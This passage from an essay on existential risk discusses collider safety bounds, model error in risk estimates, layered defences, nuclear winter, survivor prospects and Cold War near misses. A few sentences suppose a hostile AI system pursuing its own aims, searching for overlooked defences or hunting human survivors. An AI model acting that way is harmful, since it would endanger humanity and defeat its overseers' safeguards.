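To close this gap, the physicists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space and leave slow debris. New stars would sweep up any strangelets in the debris and later explode, so the number of exploding stars astronomers see limits how often these collisions can produce strangelets. From this they calculated that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth over ten years was below 2 in 100 million. But their bound also fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but last long enough to do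 damage on Earth. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged both gaps and said their confidence rested mainly on the physics of strangelets.

Kent objected that these bounds were far less comforting than the physicists had claimed. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million amounts to an expected 120 deaths. The weakest bound that the Brookhaven reviewers drew from the Moon, 1 in 100,000, amounts to 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders. Dar and colleagues' bound is also compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth if the collider ran for 500 million years, which they had claimed would be safe. That is 50 million ten-year runs, each with a risk of up to 2 in 100 million.

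The Brookhaven reviewers had made similar reassurances in their first draft but withdrew them after Kent's criticism. As Kent understood it, the US government had by then authorised the collider partly on the basis of that draft. He compared the bounds with British nuclear waste rules, which allow a yearly risk of about one in a million that a handful of people die. To be consistent with those rules, the yearly risk of killing everyone would have to be well below 10^−15, even without counting future generations.

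Kent stressed that a bound on the risk from RHIC is different from an estimate of it, and that according to current physics the true risk is zero. His criticism applies to anyone who relies on the bound alone.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because we could only find ourselves on a planet that had survived. They looked instead at things whose destruction would not have prevented us from existing, such as the other planets and very old stars. This does not work for vacuum decay, because it would reach us at the same moment as the light showing what else it had destroyed. For vacuum decay, they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets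 that had formed earlier. They concluded that natural catastrophes of these kinds happen less than once in a billion years. They took accelerators to be at least a thousand times less likely than nature to cause one, so they put the yearly risk from accelerators below 10^−12.

Kent pointed out in his reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that an asteroid or strangelet cannot destroy a planet that has not yet formed, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence of how often such things strike. He is right, but vacuum decay would destroy a region of space with or without planets, and the argument in the longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper needs the formation date only for that case. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. On the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, accelerators are only ten times less likely than nature to cause a disaster, which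 would raise the bound to 10^−10.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

By 2008 public concern had moved to the possibility that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then nearing completion at CERN in Geneva, might create black holes. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek, one of the Brookhaven reviewers, had assumed that accelerators of the time could not make any. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined that assumption. In some theories space has extra dimensions too small to notice, and gravity is strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to produce microscopic black holes.

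In a new safety review commissioned by CERN, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth. The equivalent of the whole LHC programme has therefore already happened about 100,000 times on this planet alone. But the difference in speed matters here too, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might stay inside it.

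Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this by assuming, step by step, that accepted physics was wrong. The standard view, based on Stephen Hawking's prediction, is that a microscopic black hole evaporates almost instantly. They supposed that it does not. Most of these black holes would start out electrically charged, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, which have survived. A black hole could lose its charge, but only by a process that relies on the same quantum principles as evaporation. The idea of a black hole that is both stable and neutral is therefore contradictory, or nearly so.

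Giddings and Mangano nevertheless asked what such a black hole would do. The answer depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional behaviour to its familiar form. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth came to harm. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside extremely dense white dwarfs and neutron stars and consumed them, yet astronomers see such stars that are more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so there is no distance at which the LHC could be dangerous. Where they were uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

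### When the argument itself may be wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at an Oxford conference. A number that small cannot be the whole risk, because physicists make mistakes far more often than that. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed how a risk estimate can include model error, which is the possibility that the argument or calculation behind the estimate is wrong.

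Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and their probabilities add up: P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). The probability of two things both happening is the probability of the second multiplied by the probability of the first given the second. This gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

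A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term is then just under 0.000000001 and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Other inputs give different results:

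| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10% |

Once the reported risk is very small, making it smaller barely changes the total. The total then depends mostly on how likely the argument is to be flawed and how bad things would be if it were. When the reported risk is already large, as in the last row, a small chance of error makes little difference.

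One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for the chance that a scientific argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also counted about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' strangelet argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error, which is far higher than the risk it was meant to rule out.

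"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors in calculation, in theory, and in the model that applies a theory to a particular case. Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old contained an error of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from within.

Ord and colleagues' example of a model error is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the actual yield was 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the underlying physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The full official explanation was still secret when the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014)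 appeared.

According to *Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), the laboratory cabled the scientific leaders an upper limit of about 15 megatons eleven days before the test. It did not expect a yield that high but said safety planning should allow for it, so the result was not the complete surprise it is often said to be. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had planned the aircraft's distances around an even higher limit, which may have saved lives. Kunkle and Ristvet think the fallout that overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation would have reached them even at the expected yield, which makes it a largely separate failure.

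Castle Bravo therefore shows why a deliberately pessimistic limit is more useful than a best estimate. LA-602 used such limits, but its lowest safety factor was only 1.6, and the prediction for Castle Bravo was wrong by a factor of more than two. The case that the air would not ignite would have been much weaker if it had depended on that safety factor alone.

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, out of a population of 6.5 billion, and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must then be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

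That seems too demanding. A mistake in a safety argument does not make the feared event likely. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that the assumptions that defeat the cosmic-ray bounds on strangelets do not make a collider any more likely to produce one. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, black holes would have to form, fail to evaporate, lose their charge and yet leave dense stars intact. The chance of all that could easily be far below 0.15 per cent. But Ord and colleagues are right that somebody has to argue for this, and the new argument could also be flawed.

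Independent arguments help most. If three arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, all three would fail in only one case in a billion. Real arguments usually share some assumptions, so the gain is smaller. Ord and colleagues still praised Giddings and Mangano for layering their arguments so that each protects against a failure in the one before. Ord and colleagues also recommended that one team of experts assess the risk as objectively as it can, while a second plays devil's advocate and tries to show that the danger is real.

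Model error deserves this much attention only when somebody has described a mechanism worth calculating. Some critics worry that taking model error seriously would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

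### Dangers that depend on choices

Physicists can settle whether a feared process is possible when it follows well-tested laws and the safety margins remain large under pessimistic assumptions. The case is stronger if similar conditions have occurred many times in nature without causing disaster. Atmospheric ignition meets the first two conditions, and collider disasters come close to meeting all three. A small chance of error remains in both cases, but there is no good reason to count either as a serious threat to humanity.

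Nuclear war is different because we already know the bombs work. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the danger of the hydrogen bomb "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior". Calculations about nitrogen can't show whether a government will launch its missiles, or whether anyone would survive. Tegmark and Bostrom also say that their bounds do not cover nuclear annihilation or engineered microorganisms. High-energy collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years without catastrophe, but there is no such record for laboratories that design diseases or AI systems that pursue their own aims.

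Adding up safety margins is also less reliable when the danger depends on choices. Unlike nitrogen nuclei, an attacker can search for the one case that the defenders overlooked, and a sufficiently capable AI system might do the same. Physics can still rule out particular weapons or routes to disaster, but someone who wants to cause harm can then try another.

The probabilities in such cases have to come largely from expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal in managing risk, and that the worry about tiny probabilities of enormous harm hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, a mistake in it almost certainly means that the true risk is higher, but if the estimate is 10 per cent, a mistake could just as well mean that the risk is much lower.

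## Following a disaster from first harm to the last survivor

Even when the feared mechanism works, much more must happen before a disaster kills everyone. New diseases, weapons and kinds of accident appear in every generation, but hardly any could have ended humanity. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) explains this with three layers of defence, all of which a danger must get past to cause extinction.

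The first layer of defense is prevention. People tend to avoid and discourage whatever harms them, so most catastrophes never start. A laboratory's safety rules, for example, might keep a deadly germ from escaping. The second layer is response, which means containing the harm before it becomes global. If the germ escaped, quarantine might contain it. The third layer is resilience. People live all over the planet, some of them cut off for months at a time or with years of stored food, so a disaster that kills most of humanity may still leave enough survivors to rebuild. If quarantine failed, some remote islanders might never catch the germ.

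### How a disaster starts and grows

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify dangers by how they get past each layer. Some get past prevention because they are natural, such as an asteroid strike. The rest depend on how many people it takes to cause the harm, and on whether those people foresee it or intend it:

| | Nobody foresees the harm | People foresee it but don't intend it | People intend it |
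|---|---|---|---|
| Few people | Unseen risk | Accident risk | Malicious risk |
| Many people | Latent risk | Commons risk | Conflict risk |

The boundary between few and many lies somewhere around 100,000 to a million people, but most plausible dangers would take either far fewer people to cause, such as a terrorist cell, or far more, such as the population of a major power. Asbestos was a latent risk, because builders used it widely before anyone knew it caused disease. Burning fossil fuels also began as a latent risk, but it is now closer to a commons risk, because people know about the damage and continue anyway.

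Disasters with different origins need different kinds of prevention. Background checks may stop a malicious employee, but they don't help against a danger nobody has noticed, which someone has to look for.

How a disaster grows determines how much chance people have to respond. A large asteroid does worldwide damage at once, so there is no smaller disaster to contain first. Other disasters grow by leverage, where a single step greatly multiplies the harm. For example, a few people in a military chain of command can start a nuclear war, because governments designed that chain to concentrate power. An epidemic spreads by cascade, through many moderate steps, as each patient infects a few others.

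Cascades usually give people the most opportunities to step in, and an early response helps much more than a late one. If an outbreak doubles every week, a response that begins four weeks sooner faces one-sixteenth as many cases. People lose this advantage when a disease spreads for a long time before causing symptoms, or when a crisis moves faster than they can react or destroys the trust they need to cooperate.

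### How a disaster could reach everyone

A catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would leave about 800 million alive. To cause extinction, it would also have to kill the rest or leave them unable to survive in the long run. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this last stage the endgame and describe five ways it could happen.

A ubiquity risk is present everywhere that people are or could plausibly be. Examples are a burst of gamma rays that strikes the whole planet and enough poison in the atmosphere to kill anyone who breathes it. The burning atmosphere that Teller worried about would have been another. No refuge on the Earth's surface would be safe, though a self-sufficient settlement on another planet might be.

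A vector risk, such as a pandemic, reaches people because they carry it with them. To cause extinction, a pandemic would have to be extremely deadly and spread everywhere before people noticed and isolated themselves. It would also have to infect submarine crews, people in disaster shelters and peoples who have almost no contact with outsiders. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that building more shelters would add little protection, because these isolated groups already exist.

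In an agency risk, an agent such as a group of people or a hostile AI system deliberately tries to reach everyone. Remoteness protects people from a germ because it does not look for them. An intelligent pursuer can anticipate where they will hide, and can try again after missing them the first time.

A habitat risk makes the environment unable to support human life, and the damage lasts long enough for the species to die out. For example, dust from an asteroid impact might stop crops from growing for many years. A slow change could also do this without killing anyone directly, by keeping births too low to replace each generation. If every generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would fall to fewer than a thousand in 23 generations, or about six centuries.

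A capability risk removes an ability humanity needs in the long run, such as adapting to new circumstances. The main example is an unrecoverable collapse. Hundreds or thousands of years later, the survivors' descendants might die in a disaster that a technological society could easily have averted. This is the least direct of the five routes, and the hardest to distinguish from a setback humanity would eventually overcome.

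The same weapon can lead to different kinds of disaster. A false alarm might start a nuclear war whose smoke blocks so much sunlight that nobody can grow food, which would be a habitat risk. Another nuclear war might grow out of a conventional one and leave people alive but unable to rebuild, which would be a capability risk. Food stores would help in the first case, while preserving technical knowledge might matter more in the second.

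Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave aside existential catastrophes that don't end in extinction. Resilience as they describe it would do little against permanent disempowerment. A regime that controlled the world's governments, weapons and industry would not need to find every person on a remote island, and those people's survival would not give humanity back control of its future.

### Multiplying the layers

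The framework gives a simple formula. Let *c* be the chance that a danger gets past prevention in a given period. Let *g* be the chance that it then gets past response and becomes a global catastrophe, and let *e* be the chance that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. The total chance of extinction is

p = c × g × e.

Suppose a danger has a 30 per cent chance of starting this century (*c*), a 20 per cent chance of becoming global if it starts, and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone if it becomes global (*e*). The chance of extinction is then *p* = 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0006, or 0.06 per cent. Halving any of the three factors halves this risk, so cutting *c* from 30 to 15 per cent has the same effect as cutting *e* from 1 to 0.5 per cent. But cutting *c* by one percentage point removes only a thirtieth of the risk, while cutting *e* by one point removes all of it.

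Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor the available money could halve the most times. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 and hard to change, so it makes sense to spend on deflecting the asteroid and securing food. When every layer has a reasonable chance of working, a large enough budget should be split among them, because the cheapest improvements to each soon run out.

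### Layers that fail together

The formula is correct, but it is easy to put the wrong numbers into it. The factor *g* is the chance that response fails once prevention has failed, and *e* is the chance that resilience fails once both have failed. If one cause weakens all three layers, these chances can be much higher than each layer's ordinary failure rate.

Suppose there are ten equally likely worlds. In nine of them, governments are competent and cooperate, and each of the three layers fails 10 per cent of the time. In the tenth, governments are at war or paralysed, and each layer fails 90 per cent of the time. Within any one world, the layers fail independently. Averaged over the ten worlds, each layer fails 18 per cent of the time, and using that average for all three layers gives a risk of 0.18³, or about 0.6 per cent, that they all fail. The true risk is (0.9 × 0.1³) + (0.1 × 0.9³)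 = 0.0009 + 0.0729, or about 7.4 per cent. That is nearly 13 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the tenth world.

| Layer | Average failure rate | Failure rate once the earlier layers have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 18% | 18% |
| Response | 18% | 50% |
| Resilience | 18% | 82% |
| All three | 0.6% | 7.4% |

The figures in the right-hand column rise because each failure is evidence that we are in the tenth world. The chance of that is 10 per cent before anything goes wrong, 50 per cent once prevention has failed, and 90 per cent once response has failed too.

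In this example, halving every layer's failure rate in the good worlds would only lower the total from 7.4 to 7.3 per cent. Halving the chance of the bad world, from one in ten to one in twenty, would lower it to about 3.7 per cent.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out such interactions, but they do discuss "risk factors" that weaken several layers without threatening extinction themselves. A regional war might make governments less willing to cooperate on anything else, and growing dependence on distant suppliers might leave each country less able to cope alone. One disaster can also remove the protection against the next. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra planes there, and the congestion forced planes to taxi and take off on the same runway.

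### From burning cities to famine

The formula is hard to fill in for a real danger such as nuclear war. Prevention has held since 1945, though there have been near misses. If it failed, the explosions might kill hundreds of millions of people, mostly in the countries under attack. Smoke could spread the harm to everyone else.

Burning cities give off black soot. If the soot rises above the weather, at roughly 12 kilometres, no rain washes it out. Sunlight heats it and lifts it higher still, and it can then spread around the world and shade the ground for years. In the 1980s scientists warned that soot from a war between the superpowers could cause a "nuclear winter". Robock and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, found that a much smaller war might also have global effects. They modelled 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs exploding over subtropical cities.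 Those bombs would have less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals, but in the model their soot caused significant cooling for years.

Mills and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could produce about five million tonnes of soot. In their model, the amount of soot in the upper atmosphere took 8.7 years to drop to 37 per cent of its original level, and the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, thinned by 20 to 50 per cent over populated areas.

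In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fisheries researchers calculated what would happen to the food supply. They put six different quantities of soot into a climate model, then used the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight to drive models of four major crops and of ocean fish. From these they estimated how many people each country could feed. They assumed that international trade in food would stop and that people would finish all stored food in the first year. In the version shown here, people also eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. The last column gives the number who would have no food by the end of the second year if everyone else received the minimum they needed:

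| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a war between the United States and Russia, with strikes on several American allies and China as well. In that case average temperatures over farmland fall by as much as 14.8 degrees, and crops supply about 90 per cent fewer calories three to four years after the war. With five million tonnes of soot, the loss averages 7 per cent over the first five years, which is larger than any fall in world yields since records began in 1961.

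These death tolls depend heavily on what the survivors do. The same team found that if people shared food evenly across the world, wasted none at home and ate all the crops they now feed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. That is very optimistic, but it shows how much of the famine would result from the breakdown of trade and cooperation. The researchers also left out new food sources such as seaweed, which would reduce the number of deaths, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase it.

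### The dispute over the soot

All these figures depend on the soot reaching the upper atmosphere, and researchers at Los Alamos doubt that much of it would. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) repeated the scenario of 100 bombs but simulated the fireballs and fires as well as the climate, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they placed five million tonnes of soot directly at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, they got cooling similar to that in earlier studies. Their simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it.

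The two sides therefore largely agree about what a given amount of high-altitude soot would do to the climate. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares them and explains that they disagree about where the soot comes from and what kind of fire would follow the bombs. Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled the wrong fire, with too much wind and too little fuel, closer to a suburb's than a dense city's. They also objected that the team had simulated only 40 minutes of burning and left out the heat released when moisture in rising air condenses into cloud, which would carry soot higher.

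In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner and colleagues reported new simulations with a range of fuel loads. They said their wind was gentle enough for a firestorm, a fire so intense that it draws in air from all sides. They defended the short simulation by arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere rises early. They accepted that the effect of cloud formation needed more research. They also accepted that their fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in the concrete city centres of India and Pakistan.

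In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), a third group combined a model of individual smoke plumes with a global climate model. According to ZME Science, they found that the world would cool by 1 to 1.5 degrees if dense city centres burned, and hardly at all if only suburbs did. The cooling lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. This supports Robock's view that the amount of fuel is crucial, but also suggests that some earlier studies overestimated how long the cooling would last.

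The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by the US Congress. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how much cooling any particular war would cause. It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well, but know much less about how modern cities would burn, how much soot the fires would release and how societies would react. The uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. The committee recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results.

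The National Academies also thought that many earlier studies had assumed larger wars than are plausible with today's arsenals. Past practice suggested that a country would fire about half of its weapons and keep the rest in reserve. The committee's largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the 4,400 in the worst of the famine calculations. But Congress did not ask the committee to consider radioactive fallout, so the review leaves out one way a nuclear war could harm distant countries.

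*Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) has since tested smaller amounts of soot in a Canadian climate model that nobody had used for this purpose. With 12 million tonnes, the world was slightly warmer in the first summer and about 0.17 degrees cooler on average in years six to fifteen. With 24 million tonnes, the later cooling more than tripled, to about 0.62 degrees, because a larger share of the soot rose to heights where it could last. The model represents the upper atmosphere only coarsely, so other groups need to repeat the test, but the result suggests that one cannot simply scale the damage up or down from a single standard case.

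For existential risk, the dispute mostly affects estimates of *g*, the chance that a nuclear war becomes a global catastrophe. A regional war might remain a regional disaster if Reisner and colleagues are right, but it could starve people on every continent if Robock and colleagues are. The evidence does not settle this, so it would be unwise to rely on the soot staying low in the atmosphere.

The effect on *e* is smaller. Even in the worst famine calculation, almost 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied would still have food after two years. Australia and New Zealand would do better than most countries, though large numbers of hungry refugees might arrive there. Nuclear winter could kill most of humanity without coming close to killing everyone, unless the models are badly wrong or something else kills the survivors.

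### Whether the survivors would last

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has made the most detailed attempt to estimate what would happen to the survivors. She asked whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She judged this "exceedingly unlikely" if half the world's people died but buildings, roads and the climate were unharmed, and "very unlikely" if a nuclear war and winter killed 90 per cent. She judged it "fairly unlikely" even if 99.99 per cent died, leaving about 800,000 people in a damaged and colder world. She thought extinction would become more likely than not only when the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

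A human population might need only 100 to 1,000 people to avoid serious inbreeding. Survivors would also have what Rodriguez calls a grace period, perhaps a year to a decade, in which they could live on the food, tools and fuel left behind while they learned to farm and fish. She takes seriously the fact that many European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they did not know how the Inuit hunted. But one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and other survivors could learn from them or from books.

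Rodriguez's strongest argument is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose eight million people are left, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same chance of dying out, the chance of losing every group would be 45 per cent, but she finds it hard to believe that groups so large would almost always fail.

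This calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', the same assumption that caused trouble with the defence layers. A local drought or a poisoned well affects only a few groups, but a long worldwide winter, a disease that travellers keep spreading or an enemy hunting for survivors would affect many at once. If there is a 5 per cent chance of conditions in which no group can survive, the risk of extinction is at least 5 per cent, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges this assumption and argues that disasters rarely strike every region equally hard. Her argument is convincing for nuclear war but much less so for an agency risk.

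Her work is also preliminary, as she says. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* describes her as possibly the person who has spent the most time on this question, yet she reports spending only two or three hours on some parts of it, such as whether people could farm during a nuclear winter. For fallout, she took an old estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would make 30 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere lethal, and scaled it down to 7.5 per cent for today's arsenals of about 2,500 megatons. That is a reasonable first guess, but fallout also depends on where and how the bombs explode.

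### Whether they would rebuild

Humanity could survive a collapse without ever recovering from it. Rodriguez did not try to estimate the chance that survivors would never regain advanced technology, or that a second catastrophe would strike them. Haydn Belfield discusses recovery in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, a book on how past societies fell or recovered. He concludes that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but that neither can be ruled out.

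Past recoveries give some grounds for optimism, but they provide little evidence about a disaster that kills 90 per cent of the world's people. Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bomb, and Rome took some 1,400 years to pass its ancient peak. Both had help from outside or neighbours who had kept their skills, and nobody would be in a position to help after a global collapse. No disaster on record has killed more than about a fifth of the world's people.

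The best reason to expect recovery is that the survivors would have books, refined metal and machines to copy, and would know that things such as vaccines and electric motors are possible. If 99 per cent of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly as many as lived in 2500 BC, and they would know far more than anyone did then.

The main worry is fuel, because the first industrial societies grew on coal that was easy to reach, and people have already burned much of it. Survivors might have to make steel and build power stations with charcoal, or with what they could salvage from old dams and turbines. The shortage of coal would probably slow them down, which gives people today another reason to leave some accessible coal in the ground. It is much less clear whether the shortage would stop them altogether, because they would have a very long time to find another way.

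A slow recovery has its own dangers. Books rot and machines rust, so the survivors would have fewer usable ones each century. They would also face natural hazards without modern defences. If rebuilding took 10,000 years and the natural extinction rate were 1 in 87,000 a year, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bound, the chance of dying out first would be about 11 per cent. The real figure is probably much lower.

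Repeated collapse may be a greater danger than a slow recovery. A rebuilt civilisation would eventually rediscover nuclear weapons and whatever else had destroyed the last one. If civilisation had a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, its chance of recovering from seven in a row would be less than half.

Belfield thinks the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate a world that recovered. The people who controlled the food and weapons after a collapse might shape the recovered world's institutions for a very long time. If they founded a permanent tyranny, the recovery would end in an existential catastrophe.

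## What our survival so far does and does not show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so we don't know from experience how well humanity would recover from a large nuclear war. Some people conclude that the danger was exaggerated, while others point to the times when a war nearly started and conclude that the world has been lucky. To choose between these views, we need to know how close those occasions came to war and how much anyone can infer from 81 years without a nuclear attack.

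### Two near misses

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and planes were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. That night the submarine had to surface to charge its batteries. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade. Arkhipov later described blinding searchlights, cannon fire and planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead.

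Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, told the rest of the story in a 2012 interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022). Savitsky thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get down the narrow stairway because a signals officer and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, so he called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

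In a more famous version, Arkhipov refused to permit the launch. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets that version beside another in which the submarine never came close to firing. The evidence is thin. Arkhipov gave his only public account in 1997, after Savitsky had died, and left out his own part. According to a press report on the National Security Archive's site, he said that the captain "physically could not give any orders", which is hard to reconcile with Ketov's story. Ketov was not aboard, and the crew members who support him did not see what happened on the tower. Savitsky probably panicked and Arkhipov probably calmed him, but nobody can now say how near the submarine came to firing.

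The other famous case is a false alarm. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Tension was already high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people, as RFE/RL recounts. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, correctly judged the alarm false. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* gives the popular version, in which he decided not to report it to his superiors.

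The computer sent its alarms up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov told his superiors that this one was mistaken. At least three more command centres stood between his and a decision. The Soviet Union had also organised its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so even if its leaders had believed the alarm, they would probably have only raised the forces' readiness until bombs exploded on Soviet soil. Petrov showed courage, but somebody else would probably have caught the error if he had not.

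Lists of near misses put these two incidents side by side, but the submarine incident is better evidence of luck than the false alarm. A blocked stairway and one calm officer may have been almost all that prevented a launch from the submarine, whereas several more people could still have stopped the false alarm from leading to one.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can rule out

If the yearly risk of nuclear war, μ, has been constant since 1945, the chance of 81 years without one is e^(−81μ). The same formula was used to put an upper limit on natural extinction risk.

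| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without a nuclear war | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 86% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 7% | 0.3% | 99.9% |

Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it gives the observed result less than a 5 per cent chance. By that standard, our record of avoiding nuclear war is compatible with any yearly risk up to about 3.7 per cent. A constant yearly risk of 7 per cent is very hard to believe. But a yearly risk of 1 per cent, which makes a nuclear war more likely than not within a century, would produce a record as good as ours 44 per cent of the time.

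The record is therefore much more useful for ruling out very high risks than for choosing among lower ones. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the yearly risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent. After 81 years without a nuclear war, they should give the 5 per cent figure only about a 1 per cent chance of being right, but the probability they give the 1 per cent figure should barely have changed, from 33 per cent to 32.

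The risk from nuclear weapons has not been constant. Only one country had them until 1949, and some years since then have been far more dangerous than others. If most of the risk comes from a few crises, we can learn little from decades of calm about what would happen in the next crisis.

### Counting the steps to a war

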